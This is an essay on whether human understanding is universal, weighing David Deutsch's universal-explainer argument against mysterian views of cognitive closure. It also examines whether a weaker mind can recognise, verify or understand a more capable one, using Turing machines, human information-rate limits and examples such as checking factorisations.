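# Whether Human Intelligence Is Universal, and Whether a Weaker Mind Can Recognise a Stronger One

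## What universality, recognition and understanding mean

The universality of human intelligence is the claim that people can, in principle, understand anything that any mind can understand. Some philosophers and scientists defend it, while others hold that people can never understand certain truths, much as a dog can't understand algebra. A related question is whether a weaker mind can tell that another mind is stronger, and whether it can check or follow what the stronger one produces. Both questions are older than electronic computers, but they have become practical now that AI systems outperform people at some intellectual work. Much of the disagreement comes from words that people ordinarily use loosely, and a classroom exercise can show how their meanings differ.

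A schoolchild who has learned long division divides 7,854 by 17. She works out how many seventeens go into 78, writes down 4, subtracts 68, brings down the 5, and carries on until nothing is left. She gets 462, and every step is right, but she may not know why bringing down a digit works or what the answer is for.

Skemp (1976), in *Relational and Instrumental Understanding*, credited Stieg Mellin-Olsen of Bergen University with pointing out that people use the word "understanding" in two senses. Relational understanding is "knowing both what to do and why". Instrumental understanding is what Skemp had previously thought of as "rules without reasons" and would not have counted as understanding. The difference shows when the problem changes. A child who knows why the rules for division work can adapt them to a number system with eight digits instead of ten, but a child who knows only the rules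 is stuck.

### Computing and explaining

Alan Turing built the theory of computation on a worker very like this child. In *On computable numbers, with an application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, Turing (1936) wanted to say exactly what a person can calculate by following rules. He pictured a computer, which in 1936 usually meant a person who did sums, writing symbols on paper divided into squares "like a child's arithmetic book". The computer sees only a limited number of squares at a time, has a limited number of states of mind, and changes at most one symbol per step. Turing then replaced the states of mind with written notes. The computer could do a single step, leave a note explaining how to continue, and forget all about it, because the note and the paper would be enough to resume the work. A different person could therefore take each step, and the result would be the same even if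 none of them understood the whole calculation.

A machine can do work of this sort. A Turing machine has a finite list of internal states, a tape of squares and a table of rules. For each state and each symbol the machine might read, the table specifies what to write, which way to move and which state comes next. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* describes one that adds. It represents the number 3 by four 1s and the number 4 by five 1s, with a 0 between the two blocks. The machine erases the first 1, changes the 0 to a 1, goes back to the left-hand end and erases one more 1. Eight 1s remain, which represent 7 in this notation. A child could follow the same rules with a pencil and a rubber without knowing that she was adding.

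Turing's larger discovery was that a single machine can do the work of all the others. He found a way to write any machine's table of rules as a string of letters that another machine could read from its tape. The universal machine keeps these rules in one region of its tape and a running record of what the imitated machine would be doing in another. It looks up the latest entry in the record, finds the rule that applies, writes the next entry, and repeats, a process computer scientists call simulation. Paulson (2022) suggests in *On Turing machines* that once Turing had the idea, he probably thought it obvious that such a machine existed, because a Turing machine imitates a clerk at a desk, and following another machine's rules is one more clerical job.

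A universal computer can run any program that any other computer can run, given enough time and memory. Apart from its finite memory, an ordinary laptop is one, and so is a patient child with endless paper.

Universality assumes unlimited time and memory. Turing's tape never runs out, and he set no limit on the number of steps. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some computable functions might need more memory than anyone could build from all the atoms in the universe. Even with unlimited time and memory, a universal machine cannot solve every problem. In the paper that introduced the universal machine, Turing proved that no machine can work out, for every machine, whether it will ever print a 0. Universal computers are also equivalent only in which answers they can reach. They may differ in how they get there, how long they take, and whether anyone involved knows what the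 answers are about.

Explanatory universality is a different property, the ability to create and understand any explanation that can be understood at all. The physicist David Deutsch calls a being with this ability a "universal explainer", and he argues that humans are universal explainers. In an interview with Nautilus, he preferred the word "people", to include any beings elsewhere in the universe with the same ability.

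Computational universality does not by itself establish explanatory universality. Someone might argue that it does by supposing that a mind far superior to ours is a program running on some computer. A person with pencil, paper and enough time can run any program, including that one. On this argument, the person must therefore be able to understand whatever the superior mind understands.

The last step does not follow. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis*, a human being can work through a program's instructions "without exercising any insight, intuition, or ingenuity". Somebody running the superior mind on paper may be like the child doing long division, writing correct steps without understanding them. The philosopher John Searle built an argument on this possibility, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*.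 He imagines himself alone in a room, following a program for manipulating Chinese characters. His replies convince the people outside that someone in the room speaks Chinese, though he understands none. Searle concluded that running a program could never amount to understanding, but many philosophers disagree. A common reply is that the understanding belongs to the whole system of man, program and paper. That may be right, but the man still cannot explain a sentence of Chinese, and his understanding is what matters if the question is what human beings can grasp. So Deutsch's case for human universality needs more than Turing's result, and he does offer more.

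A person can also understand something about calculations without carrying them out. Anyone who sees why the product of two odd numbers is always odd understands something about infinitely many multiplications, even if they have never done any of them.

### What "more capable" means

Two universal computers can eventually reach all the same answers but differ enormously in how much they get done in a given time. "More capable" therefore has to mean something other than "able to compute more things".

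The usual approach is to go by success. The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter collected definitions of intelligence from psychologists and AI researchers in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), among them "doing well at a broad range of tasks". *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) puts the number they surveyed at about 70. Their own formula of words was that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They also gave it a mathematical form, which takes every environment that a Turing machine can compute, scores the agent in each, and adds up the scores:

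Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ

In this expression, π is the agent and V(π, μ) is the total reward it can expect in the environment μ. K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that produces the environment, so simpler environments count for more. The sum is a theoretical measure, and *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* acknowledges that nobody can use it directly on real agents.

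Even without the formula, we can say that one mind is more capable than another, over some range of tasks, if it succeeds at more of them. On this definition, speed matters whenever a task has a deadline, as in a timed examination. Legg and Hutter refused to include limits on time or memory in their definition, which they thought "either superfluous, or wrong", although one of the definitions they had collected treats making the best use of limited resources as the essence of intelligence. This disagreement makes little difference when comparing a fast mind with a slow one, as long as the tasks have realistic deadlines, because the deadlines already penalise slow thinking.

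Combining all the successes into one number is a further assumption, because the ranking can depend on how much each task counts. Suppose Anna scores 90 in algebra and 20 in French, and Ben scores 50 in each. If the subjects count equally, Anna leads by 55 to 50. If French counts double, Ben leads by 50 to 43. When one mind does at least as well as the other at every task and better at some, any sensible weighting gives the same order. Otherwise it is safer to name the domain and say that Anna is better at algebra. Legg and Hutter wrote in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* that some researchers who study intelligence would take issue with their definition as a whole. It remains in dispute whether minds fall on a single scale at all.

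### Five things a weaker mind might do

People speak of "judging" a cleverer person, or "keeping up" with one, as if that were one ability. There are at least five.

| Ability | What the weaker mind does |
|---|---|
| Recognition | Tells, on good grounds, that another mind is more capable than itself in some domain |
| Ranking | Puts that mind in the right order among others, including others above its own level |
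| Prediction | Foresees what the other mind will do or answer |
| Verification | Establishes that an answer is correct, whether or not it knows why |
| Understanding | Grasps why an answer is correct, well enough to explain it and use it on new problems |

Recognising that other people are better than you at something is different from being able to rank them. Suppose a weekend tennis player loses 6–0, 6–0 to the best player in her county, and then by the same score to a professional. She knows that both are better than she is, but she can't tell from the scores which of them is better, because 6–0, 6–0 is the worst possible result in a two-set match. A school secretary who types up the marks for a physics exam can rank the candidates without knowing whether any of them is better at physics than she is, because she never sat the exam herself.

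Prediction can come from familiarity alone. A nurse who has worked with the same consultant for ten years can often predict which drug he will prescribe, even if she doesn't know why he prefers it, whether it is the best choice, or whether he is a better doctor than his colleague. Prediction can also be partial. A passenger can be sure that a taxi driver will get him to the station without knowing which streets they will take. Confidence in an expert is usually confidence about the result rather than the steps.

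A person can verify an answer without understanding how it was found. A man who has forgotten the combination to his safe calls a locksmith, who works at the dial for an hour and writes down six digits. When the digits open the safe, the man knows they are correct, but not how the locksmith found them. He also can't be certain that the locksmith is skilled, because the locksmith could have copied the digits from a slip of paper under the desk. Checking an answer often takes much less work than finding one. A child who would need all afternoon to find two whole numbers, both greater than 1, that multiply to 8,633 can confirm in a minute that 89 and 97 do.

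A pupil understands her teacher's explanation of why most coasts have two high tides a day if she can explain it to a friend and work out what would happen if the moon were closer. She need not have verified the measurements it rests on, or have been able to predict before the lesson what the teacher would say. If she had read the same explanation in an unsigned note, she could not have told whether the writer was brilliant or had copied it from an encyclopaedia.

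The abilities are still related in practice. Someone who understands an answer can usually think of a way to verify it. A long run of verified answers to problems that the verifier could not have solved is good evidence that whoever produced them is more capable than the verifier, at least at problems of that kind.

### Why the two questions are independent

Whether human understanding is universal depends on what people could grasp with unlimited time, memory and help, while recognising a stronger mind depends on what they can tell from the evidence they actually have. Human understanding could be universal even if people couldn't recognise a stronger mind, and the reverse is also possible.

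Even if people are universal explainers, a machine could still be far faster than they are. A clerk who carries out one step of a calculation every second, without stopping, needs nearly 32 years to do what a machine running at a billion steps a second does in one second. She could in principle check all of the machine's work, but not within her working life. If she saw only the answers, and not how long they took, she might not notice that the machine was faster, because correct answers to the same sum look alike. Easy tasks also hide superiority. An adult who knows how to play noughts and crosses can draw every game against an equal, and also against any more intelligent opponent.

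Suppose instead that human beings are subject to what philosophers call cognitive closure, meaning that their minds are by constitution unable to reach certain truths. They might still recognise a superior mind by its results, because a person can recognise an ability without having it. Colour blindness gives a rough model. A man who cannot tell red from green can test whether his sister can. He takes a red card and a green card that are otherwise identical and have the name of the colour on the back. Twenty times he picks one at random, shows her the front, asks for the colour and turns the card over to check. If she gets all twenty right, he has excellent grounds for thinking that she can do something he cannot, since she would have about one chance in a million of doing so by guessing. He could also test other people and rank them by their mistakes. The comparison is imperfect because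 he lacks a power of perception, and he can understand the physics of colour as well as anybody.

The test works only because the man can check each answer against the words on the back of the cards, without relying on his sister. Without those words, he would have twenty confident replies and no way to tell skill from bluff. People can check a weather forecast independently within a day or two, but they may never be able to check a theory of why there is something rather than nothing.

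## Deutsch's argument that people can explain anything explicable

David Deutsch set out his case for human universality in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He was answering the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who had speculated that parts of reality might be beyond our brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch thinks this cannot be so. His reasons come from three different chapters, and put together they run roughly like this:

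1. The world is explicable.
2. Suppose people could not explain some part of the world, and extra speed and memory would not help. That part would then be inexplicable, and believing in it would amount to believing in the supernatural.
3. Systems that people invent for a narrow purpose sometimes become universal through one small change, as numerals and computers did.
4. Human brains are universal computers.
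5. One universal computer can therefore outdo another only in speed and memory, and people can make up those differences with tools, from pencil and paper to faster machines.

If Deutsch is right, an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that could think about any subject people can, would be a person in his sense of the word. It might think much faster than we do, but it could not understand anything that we couldn't in principle understand too.

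The fourth premise is the least controversial, since anyone with enough patience and paper can follow a program, as Turing's clerk did. The other four need more defence, and so does the step from the five premises to the conclusion.

### Whether a limit would be supernatural

Science has explained a great deal, which is a reason to expect it to explain more, but not everything. Scientific American's *Is David Deutsch's Vision of Endless Understanding Delusional?*, a blog post about the book, called his hope that science will keep making the world more comprehensible "delusional thinking". That might be a fair criticism of a forecast, but Deutsch was talking about what is possible. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *David Deutsch*, he told Dwarkesh Patel that unlimited horizons do not guarantee that we will get anywhere, or even that we won't start declining tomorrow.

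The second premise is weaker, because "explicable" can mean explicable to people or explicable to some mind. Rees was imagining a phenomenon with an explanation that some other mind could grasp but people could not. That would involve nothing supernatural, because a limit on how much a human brain can hold in mind would be an ordinary fact of biology, like the limit on how high people can jump.

Deutsch compares a realm that only superhumans could explain to the Greek myth of Persephone, whose yearly stay in the underworld was supposed to cause winter. He argues that if we accept such a realm, we had no need to give up the myth. This is a good reply to someone who says that consciousness is mysterious because our minds aren't built to understand it, and who offers no further explanation. It is a weaker reply to someone who says only that there may be some limit to what people can explain.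 That person can still reject the myth for the usual reasons, such as that Australia has summer when Greece has winter.

Deutsch gave Patel a more careful version of the argument, conceding that his view is philosophical and that no experiment could prove it wrong. But he said that anyone who claims something is impossible must explain why. Without that requirement, a person could just as well claim that Patel had been replaced by a robot a minute earlier. Mathematicians have met this requirement by proving that certain propositions are undecidable. Deutsch added that even a limit of this kind need not prevent understanding. If the laws of physics contained a function that nobody could compute, physicists could still write it as f(x) and study its properties, though they could predict less.

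But the requirement applies to Deutsch too, because "people can explain anything explicable" is a sweeping claim about minds. The lack of a good argument for a limit only leaves the question open. Deutsch needs a positive reason to think that human explanation has no limit, and he bases it on how other systems have become universal.

### How a system becomes universal

Roman numerals have a letter for a thousand, M, but none for anything higher. A scribe who wants to write ten thousand must repeat M ten times or invent a new symbol. Our numerals, which came from India, can represent any whole number using only ten digits and the rule that a digit's value depends on its place. A merchant who adopted them to do his accounts also gained a way to write numbers far larger than he would ever need.

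Deutsch calls this a jump to universality. Big Think cites Jacquard looms and Charles Babbage's engines as examples that predate Turing's. A Jacquard loom reads its pattern from punched cards, so a weaver can change the pattern by changing the cards. Babbage first designed an engine to calculate mathematical tables, then one that users could program.

Big Think also reports Deutsch's observation that all such systems are digital, meaning they use separate symbols instead of continuously varying quantities. This is because small errors can otherwise build up and spoil a long chain of steps. If a thousand carpenters in turn cut a stick to match the previous one, the last stick may be noticeably too long or too short. A thousand clerks copying a 7 in turn can avoid this buildup, because each can read a slightly smudged 7 and write a clean one.

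A universal system is universal only over some range. Decimal numerals can express every whole number, but no finite string of decimal digits exactly equals a third. Turing defined the range for computing as whatever a person could calculate by following rules, and then showed how to build a single machine that covered it. But there is no agreed definition of the set of all possible explanations, and nobody has proved that any kind of mind can reach all of them. So far the evidence is an analogy with systems such as numerals, though explaining may have made the same sort of jump as they did.

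### Running a program and writing one

Some of Deutsch's admirers think his argument rests on more than an analogy. *David Deutsch Eats Rationalism*, a sympathetic essay, states that the universality of people "falls out of the Church-Turing Thesis", which says that a Turing machine can do anything a person can do by following rules. One difficulty is that a person can follow rules without understanding what the rules achieve, as a schoolchild can when doing long division.

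The argument has another difficulty, even if every act of understanding consists in running some program. A universal computer can run any program, but only if it has the program. A laptop can run software that translates Finnish, but without that software it can't translate a word, and it will never write such software unless it has another program for doing so.

Deutsch's argument relies on human creativity, by which he means the ability to come up with good explanations and criticise bad ones. This has to be more than trying every possibility, because a monkey at a typewriter could "create" any explanation that way. A computer could in principle find every program by trying them all, but there are 2^1000 strings of 1,000 bits, or roughly 10^301, and 1,000 bits is only enough for 125 characters of ordinary computer text. Whoever ran the search would also have to recognise the right program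 when it came up. Deutsch told Patel that we still need a better theory of how creativity works. Turing could prove that his machine was universal because he had a complete description of it, and nobody has a comparable description of human creativity.

Deutsch's own view of apes implies that universal hardware is not enough to make a universal explainer. He told Patel that an ape's brain could in principle run a fully human mind if someone made intricate enough changes to its neurons, and he guessed that its smaller memory would not prevent this. So on his account apes already have nearly all the hardware they need, but they can't explain anything because they lack the program. People might likewise lack some program that a stronger mind has.

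Deutsch has an answer to the worry that understanding some alien idea might require a special piece of brain that aliens have and people lack. He compares this to a person born without whatever part of the brain allows people to feel love. He argues that this part must itself be a computer that communicates with the rest of the brain through electrical signals and chemicals. A person fitted with an artificial device that computed the same signals and adjusted the same chemicals could therefore feel love.

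If the brain is a computer, this seems right. But it changes the claim from what people can understand to what they could understand after someone rebuilt part of their brains. Rees could accept the revised claim without retracting anything he said. Someone would also have to know what to build. Surgeons could in principle copy the part needed for love from other people, but for an idea that no human has ever grasped, the only available designer might be the superior mind, and the patient would have to trust its account of what the device did.

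### Whether explaining comes in degrees

Deutsch is more tentative about this than his admirers. In chapter 7 of the book, he calls it his "guess" that every AI would be a general-purpose explainer. He allows that there might be other levels of universality on the way, but sets them aside because he knows of no plausible argument for them.

The theory of computation gives some reason to take them seriously, because there are several levels below the universal machine. The simplest machines have a fixed number of internal states and no other memory. Such a machine can read a line of brackets of any length and report whether the number of brackets is even. It can't reliably tell whether every opening bracket has a matching closing one, because the nesting may be too deep for it to track with its fixed number of states. A machine that also has a stack of notes, of any height, from which it can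 read and remove only the top one, can match brackets to any depth. But it can't reliably check whether a row of *a*s is followed by the same number of *b*s and then the same number of *c*s. A Turing machine can do both.

A creature whose mind worked like the second machine could solve infinitely many problems that defeated the first. It might well conclude, wrongly, that it had made the jump to universality. We have good reason to think that Turing machines are at the top in computing, because the other definitions of "following rules" that mathematicians proposed turned out to cover the same calculations. Nobody has a similar result about explanations, so we can't tell from our long run of successes whether humans are at the top or in the middle, like that creature.

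Patel gave the example of a cat that opens a door by jumping on the handle, although it has never seen another cat do so. He thought this might be a limited form of creativity, and that if cats' creativity can be limited, people's might be too. Deutsch attributed the cat's success to a sophisticated program in its genes that can deal with situations no cat has met before. He said that telling a story takes creativity and that cats can't do it. He may be right about cats, but limited creativity could exist even if cats don't have it.

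Differences between people were the harder case for Deutsch. Patel said that 21 to 24 per cent of Americans had scored at the lowest level of the National Adult Literacy Survey, and that they could not find the expiry date on a driving licence or add up a bank deposit slip. He asked whether they could have explained quantum computing, the field Deutsch helped to found. If not, he said, the theory of universal explainers seemed to fail.

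Deutsch agreed that severe brain damage can leave a person unable to do such things. But if the figure was 24 per cent of the population, he said, the cause was "definitely not hardware". It had to be software, by which he meant the ideas, habits and wishes people have picked up. He mentioned the podcaster Brett Hall, who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to do the work of learning it. Some of Deutsch's own relatives had to migrate a couple of generations ago and quickly learned languages they had never expected to speak. Similarly, he thought, people who can't read a driving licence belong in effect to a different culture. They would have to learn a good deal of ours before quantum computing made sense to them, but they could learn it.

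Patel asked why people would choose to do badly at exactly the things a less able person would do badly at, and accept lower pay as a result. He also said that the IQ scores of identical twins raised in different families have a correlation of 0.8, about as high as that between one person's scores on two different days. Deutsch replied that correlations are everywhere and that researchers can't control for everything. He suggested that IQ might be determined by how well adults treat a child between the ages of three and a half and four and a half, and that identical twins might get similar treatment because of something about their appearance. Patel pointed out that researchers had never found such a trait, even though parents in different families would all have to be responding to it.

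Patel made the stronger argument in this part of the exchange. Deutsch gave no evidence for the unknown trait, and a common problem can still have a hardware cause. Short-sightedness, for example, affects at least a quarter of people in many countries, usually because their eyeballs are too long. But the twin studies don't refute Deutsch. An inherited difference in IQ might be a difference in speed or memory, which his theory permits, or in the software that people start with, which he thinks genes can supply and learning can change.

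It is hard to see how evidence from adult learners could count against Deutsch's claim. If a woman studied quantum computing for ten years with a patient teacher and still didn't understand it, Deutsch could reply that she hadn't really wanted to, or that she needed another ten years, and either reply might be true. His claim is about what people could do under the best possible conditions, so we can infer very little from it about what a particular adult will manage under her actual conditions.

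### How much fits into a lifetime

The same difficulty arises with speed and memory. Deutsch told Patel that both can be "augmented to the level of any other entity that is in the universe". Patel objected that human memory and speed are not so easy to expand, but he put the point off and they never properly returned to it.

The objection in its purest form is that a universal machine has unlimited memory and a brain does not, so for any real brain or computer, some programs are too long to fit. Deutsch answers that we should distinguish limits of time and memory from limits on the kinds of computation a machine can do, because otherwise we miss what universality is. Patel also asked him whether only a finite amount of matter might be within our reach. Deutsch said that theories of cosmology change about once a decade, and that even if this one were true, the limit would come from the universe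 and not from our brains, and we would still choose what to fill the available memory with.

That distinction is sound, but what people will ever understand depends on the size of the limits as well as their kind. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, collected measurements of how fast people take in information or act on it, and found that most were near 10 bits per second. A bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Twenty well-chosen questions can pick out one thing from about a million, so someone who takes a few seconds to think of a thing for a game of Twenty Questions is working at 10 bits per second or less.

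One of their examples is a fast typist, who manages 120 words a minute. At five characters to a word, that is ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, which gives 10 bits per second. Another is a competitor who memorised a scrambled Rubik's cube in about 5.5 seconds before solving it blindfolded. The cube has about 2^65 possible arrangements, so he took in 65 bits, or nearly 12 per second. The other figures vary, but not by much compared with the speed of a computer:

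| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits for five minutes | 4.9 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Listening to English | about 13 |
| Memorising a shuffled pack of cards | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |

The numbers depend partly on what one counts. *From "um" to "yeah"* (2024) used a language model to measure how surprising each word was in ordinary English conversation, and arrived at 13 bits per second. An earlier study of speech in different languages had found 39, mainly because it took less account of how context makes the next word easier to guess. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) summarises a more basic objection from Sauerbrei and Pruszynski's comment on the estimate, in which they argue that the limit seems to apply to deliberate thought but not to the unconscious control of movement, which carries far more information. This objection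 matters less here than it does for a theory of the brain, because following an explanation is deliberate thought, and Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025) quotes Sauerbrei calling the findings on conscious tasks "airtight".

So take 10 bits per second as a rough figure. Eighty years is about 2.5 billion seconds, and a person who never slept would take in

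10 bits per second × 2.5 × 10^9 seconds = 2.5 × 10^10 bits,

or a little over 3 gigabytes. Zheng and Meister did the same sum for a sleepless century and got about 3 × 10^10 bits. The assumption that nobody sleeps is generous, but 10 bits per second is slow for reading. The two roughly cancel out, since a person who read at 45 bits per second for a little over five hours a day would average 10 bits per second around the clock.

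At five bits per word, 2.5 × 10^10 bits of English text is five billion words, or 50,000 books of 100,000 words each. People read far fewer than that. *Topic Modeling the Reading and Writing Behavior of Information Foragers* (2019) estimates that someone who reads two books a week for 70 years will finish 7,280. The highest claim it found was from the British prime minister William Gladstone, who said he had read 22,000.

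Zheng and Meister estimate that the connections in a human brain could store up to 50 terabytes, about ten thousand times more than genes and a lifetime of experience could put there. If they are right, people run out of time to learn long before they run out of storage.

Suppose an explanation is 5 × 10^10 bits long. A person who started reading it at birth would be halfway through at 80. Deutsch could correctly say that nothing about it is beyond human understanding in principle, since another 80 years would be enough to finish it, but the reader would die before then.

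### Summaries, writing and teams

Often nobody needs to read the whole thing, because someone could write a summary. Deutsch can rightly point out that explanations themselves make things shorter. A table of where the planets will be every night for a thousand years is very long. Newton's laws and the planets' present positions and speeds fit on a page, and with enough calculation they yield nearly all of the table. Bits measure what a reader could not have predicted, so the table contains hardly anything new for a reader who has that page. No great scientific explanation so far has come anywhere near 2.5 × 10^10 bits, even including the mathematics that a student has to learn first.

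Some knowledge does not shrink like this. Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, gives the example of the Rubik's cube. Any arrangement can be solved in 20 moves or fewer, but Griffiths writes that the shortest solutions have so little structure that they amount to a lookup table. Even with just one bit per arrangement, the table would take more than a billion lifetimes to read. The fastest human solvers use about 50 moves, and their methods fit in a short booklet.

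Deutsch could fairly say that a lookup table isn't an explanation. Anyone can understand what the table is for and why it would work without reading it. It remains an open question whether any real explanation, meaning an account of why something is so, is as hard to shorten as the table. Nobody has produced one, but people could hardly have found one by their usual methods, because they find and pass on only explanations short enough for a person to think of.

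Writing helps with some of this. It lets people keep what they would otherwise forget, and pass it on after they die. But they can't read their notes any faster than other text, and they can keep only a few things in mind at once. *Topic Modeling the Reading and Writing Behavior of Information Foragers* cites George Miller's 1956 estimate of seven items, plus or minus two. People stretch this limit by grouping things together. Someone who reads 10661945 as the dates 1066 and 1945 has two items to remember instead of eight, and experts can pack a great deal into a single item. But a person who wants to see how forty things depend on each other has to find a way of grouping them first, and writing them down doesn't provide one.

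Dividing up the work is more promising. If an explanation is 1,000 lifetimes long, 1,000 people could each read one part and summarise it in a book of 100,000 words. A director reading at 10 bits per second could then finish all 1,000 books in about 19 months. But each book can hold only one 50,000th of what its author read. If a detail in part 12 matters only because of a detail in part 700, neither author has any reason to mention it, so the director will never learn of it. The team's success depends on whether the explanation divides into parts that have little to do with one another.

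Griffiths traces much of what is distinctive about human thinking to three limits: people have little time, each has one brain with fixed computing power, and they can't copy the contents of one brain into another. We break problems into parts because we can't work on the whole at once. He argues that a system with enough computing power doesn't need intermediate goals because it can plan all the way to the end. If so, what it works out may not come in parts small enough for us to follow.

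Griffiths's third limit, which affects teams most, is that people share knowledge slowly, whether through writing, teaching or scientific journals. Machines can copy what they have learned directly to other machines. Griffiths calculated that GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, had trained on as many words as a person would speak by talking continuously since the earliest pharaohs, more than 5,000 years ago. That is over 60 lifetimes of 80 years, and every copy of the model benefits from all that training. Each person has to start learning from the beginning, with considerably less than a million hours to do it.

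A team may well understand something that none of its members understands. Deutsch's claim is about people, and he could say that humanity as a whole has unlimited reach. But then an individual who wants to know whether the team's explanation is right has to trust her colleagues for the parts she hasn't read.

### Speeding up the brain

Deutsch also told Patel that if someone builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, we can use the same technology to make our own thinking just as fast.

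The device people usually imagine is an implant that connects the brain to a computer. Elon Musk has said that his company Neuralink exists to create such a link, because fingers are too slow. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk's brain would communicate with the computer at about 10 bits per second, and that he could just as well use a telephone. In the blindfolded cube event, competitors spend about as long looking at the cube as turning it, which suggests that their hands don't limit their speed. The implants that Zheng and Meister reviewed were slower than both ordinary speech and their fast typist. One turned intended handwriting into text at 90 characters a minute, or 1.5 bits per second, and another reached 62 spoken words a minute.

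Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, reaches a similar conclusion by separating the signals that an implant can record from the thoughts that a person can form, choose and confirm. More electrodes give a clearer recording with fewer mistakes, but they don't necessarily make the next thought arrive sooner. Jiang also doubts that skills can be loaded into a brain, because a pianist's brain activity fits her own hands and years of practice and would not fit anyone else's. Jiang leaves open whether the brain has a faster stream of thought that existing measurements have missed. Jiang also leaves open whether an implant could write purely factual or conceptual knowledge into the brain, which matters more to Deutsch's argument.

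An implant of this kind only changes how information gets in and out of the brain. To do what Deutsch has in mind, engineers would have to speed up the thinking itself, perhaps by replacing parts of the brain with faster ones or by running a copy of the whole mind on a computer. Nobody has done either to a human being or knows how. Deutsch argues that it is possible because a brain is a computer, which is the fourth premise, and because no known law of physics forbids it.

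## The argument that some truths lie beyond human minds

Deutsch told Patel that anyone who claims something is impossible must explain why. Several philosophers had already tried to explain why some things might be impossible for humans to understand. They argue that some questions have natural answers that people can never grasp because human minds are the wrong kind of mind for them, a view called mysterianism. According to Marzęda (2020), the philosopher Owen Flanagan first used the word, but the linguist Noam Chomsky had already sketched the idea.

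### Problems and mysteries

Chomsky sorts unanswered questions into problems, which people could in principle solve, and mysteries, which they can't solve because of the way their minds work. Vlerick (2014), in *Biological constraints do not entail cognitive closure*, gives heredity as an example of a problem. Before Crick and Watson discovered the structure of DNA, nobody knew how parents pass on their traits. The same question can be a problem for one species and a mystery for another. Pérez (2005), in *Mysteries and Scandals*, points out that a theorem of Thales which people can prove is a mystery for a cockroach.

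Chomsky's reasoning draws on his work on language. He holds that children can learn a language from patchy evidence only because they are born expecting its grammar to take certain forms. The same expectations would stop them from picking up a language with a very different grammar, such as one aliens might speak. Chomsky thinks people also have a "science-forming faculty", a set of inborn abilities they use to find theories. It lets us find some theories but not others, so alien scientists with a different faculty might find theories that we never could.

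The comparison with language gives less reason than it seems to for thinking that some truths lie beyond human minds. Vlerick notes that people might be unable to pick up the alien language as young children pick up a first language, but still be able to learn it another way. A linguist might work out its grammar after twenty years of study.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued for limits on more general grounds. He reasoned that anything that learns must have some mental structure, which a brick lacks, and he could not see how a mind could have such a structure without it restricting what that mind can believe. He concluded that there are bound to be "thoughts that we are unequipped to think". Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020) observe in *The end of science?* that his argument covers every possible mind, whether or not it evolved. By that argument, a mind far more capable than ours would also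 have gaps.

Vlerick accepts that people can't think every possible thought, but denies that this puts any part of the world out of reach. He imagines two creatures that describe positions in space. One uses a pair of coordinates. The other divides the space into frames, divides each frame into smaller frames, and keeps going until it picks out the right spot. Perhaps neither can think in the other's way, but both can locate the same point as precisely as they like. Similarly, an English speaker and a French speaker can say in different words that the same cat is on the same mat.

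This shows that Fodor's conclusion doesn't follow from his premises, though it could still be true. There isn't always a second way to describe something, just as finite decimals can come close to 1/3 but never equal it. Nobody knows whether human thought has gaps like this or, if it does, whether coming close would be good enough.

Thomas Nagel makes a different argument. He suggests that some facts about a point of view are available only from that point of view. A zoologist could learn everything about how a bat finds a moth by listening for echoes and still not know what the experience is like for the bat. If Nagel is right, the obstacle is logical and has little to do with the zoologist's intelligence, so a superior mind that had never been a bat would miss the same fact. His argument therefore gives no reason to think that a stronger mind could reach truths that people cannot.

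### McGinn's definition and examples

The philosopher Colin McGinn introduced the term "cognitive closure" in 1989. A type of mind is cognitively closed to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts can't be extended far enough to grasp it. *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* (Vlerick and Boudry, 2017) sets three conditions for this. First, the obstacle must lie in the mind itself. The edge of the visible universe doesn't count, because no other creature in our position could observe anything beyond it either. Second, the obstacle must hold in principle, which excludes questions that people will leave unanswered only because they run out of time, money or interest. Third, it must be complete, so that people could never arrive at the true theory.

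McGinn's main example is how the brain produces consciousness. He thinks that some natural property of the brain explains it, but that people have only two ways of looking for that property. They can examine their own experiences, from which they learn nothing about brain tissue, or they can examine brains, where they find only tissue and never an experience. He also thinks they cannot infer what the property is. In his view, people form new theoretical concepts by analogy with the objects they perceive, which take up space, and the property is not spatial.

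McGinn says something similar about the self and free will. We have no sense that shows us selves the way sight shows us trees, and free will doesn't fit any picture we have of how the world works. He suspects that these puzzles have a common cause. People understand a subject by finding its simple parts and the rules for combining them, as they do with the words in a sentence or the lines in a geometrical figure. McGinn thinks consciousness can't be understood like this. In *Too hard for our kind of mind*, a review of McGinn in the London Review of Books, Fodor wrote that perhaps we aren't smart enough for the problem, or perhaps we are "smart in the wrong way".

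Pérez replies that physicists and chemists did not arrive at concepts such as energy, spin and valence by analogy with objects in space. She adds that McGinn gives no reason to think that combining parts is the only way people can think. Vlerick doubts that economics, epidemiology and climate science fit the pattern even now. These objections are strong because McGinn needs to show that people have no other way of forming the concept, and he has described only some of the ways people have formed concepts so far. He acknowledges that his account of how people think is speculative.

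### The argument from other animals

Mysterians also make an argument that needs no theory of how people form concepts. A dog will never understand prime numbers, however patiently someone teaches it. Human brains are evolved organs too, shaped to help our ancestors survive and reproduce, so there are probably things that we can't understand either. The psychologist Steven Pinker, who is sympathetic to this view, asks why natural selection would have given us the brainpower to comprehend the whole universe when our ancestors didn't need it.

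The Conversation's *Human intelligence* partly answers Pinker's question by pointing out that brains did not evolve to discover their own origins but have done so anyway. An ability that evolved for one purpose can serve many others, and we can't tell how many from its original purpose alone.

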